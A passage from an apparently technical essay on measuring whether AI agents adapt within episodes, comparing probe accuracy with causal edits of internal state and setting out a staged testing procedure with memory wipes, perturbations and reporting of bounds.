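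Networks trained with a weak method reached about two-thirds of the best possible score on this task, and a probe found almost no trace of the count in them. On a related counting task, longer training raised both the score and the probe's accuracy. Across a wider range of tasks, Allchin found only rare cases of networks earning high rewards without holding the hidden state in a form the probe could read. These agents only had to track a state by a known rule, so the results don't show how often scores and probe results would agree in tests of learning.

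The usual objection to probes is that they may find information the network never uses, as may have happened with the cube's size in the robot hand. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites an earlier method that removed the information a probe had found and measured how the network's behaviour changed. A probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the network depended on that information.

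*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that probes were misleading in both directions in networks that count objects in pictures. In the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from parts of the network that no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacing the activity of some parts changed the answer even though a probe could read little from them. A probe's failure to find information therefore doesn't prove that the information is absent or unimportant.

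Part of the problem is how researchers fit their probes. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) explains that even unused patterns of activity correlate slightly by chance with the quantity of interest, so a probe can be accurate while reading an irrelevant pattern. Probes fitted with a penalty on large weights came close to the patterns that researchers found by changing the activity and observing the effect.

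Changing the activity is also the best answer to the objection. Allchin edited a network's internal state to represent a different hidden state, checked whether the next action changed to match, and compared the result with that of an equally large random edit. For the robot hand, a tester could change the stored cube size from small to large and see whether the fingers open wider. The edit has to change all the information about size and nothing else, which is difficult. Such an edit is a more precise memory ablation. Probes are therefore best used to suggest what to change, while the evidence of adaptation still comes from behaviour.

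### An order of testing

When it is unclear whether an agent adapts, a tester can start with a broad comparison that takes little work, then run the detailed tests only on tasks where the comparison suggests adaptation.

1. Find every place where the agent can keep information, including its hidden state, context window, notes and files, and objects it can move. A wipe that leaves one of these untouched may have no effect. If the harness discards part of the history, also test the agent with one that keeps it.

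2. Draw tasks at random from those the agent will meet. For a sample of them, estimate how much a learner could gain over the best fixed policy. If the gain is small, add longer episodes or tasks with more to discover.

3. Run several trials of each task, once with memory and once with a wipe between trials. Match the starting conditions, score every trial separately and continue after a success. Then repeat the comparison on any task in which memory seemed to help.

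4. For the tasks that pass twice, find out what the memory contributes. Swap in a memory from the same task with a different hidden property, such as another maze layout, and check whether the agent's actions fit the borrowed memory. False rewards and false observations can then show which part of its experience matters.

5. Change the hidden property partway through an episode. By this stage the tester knows that the agent adapts, so the perturbation measures how quickly it replaces what it has learned.

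6. If no task has passed, search deliberately. Choose tasks in which exploration should pay, extend the episodes well beyond the trained length, and use probes to look for stored information about hidden properties. Count a probe's finding as adaptation only if changing that information changes the agent's performance.

Probes and other leads come late in testing because they can narrow the search too soon. In *AuditBench*, some investigators received summaries of conversations that another program had held with the target. They questioned the target about a third as often as the others, and their success rate was 30.9 percent, compared with 35.5 percent for the others. Testers who have not seen the probe results should therefore carry out the broad search.

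If the deliberate search also finds nothing, the tester should report the bound from the random sample, along with the smallest effect the test could detect, the longest episode tested and the harness used. For the 300 tasks above, with 63 runs per group, the tester would report that the agent adapts by half a standard deviation or more in at most about 1.6 percent of such tasks.
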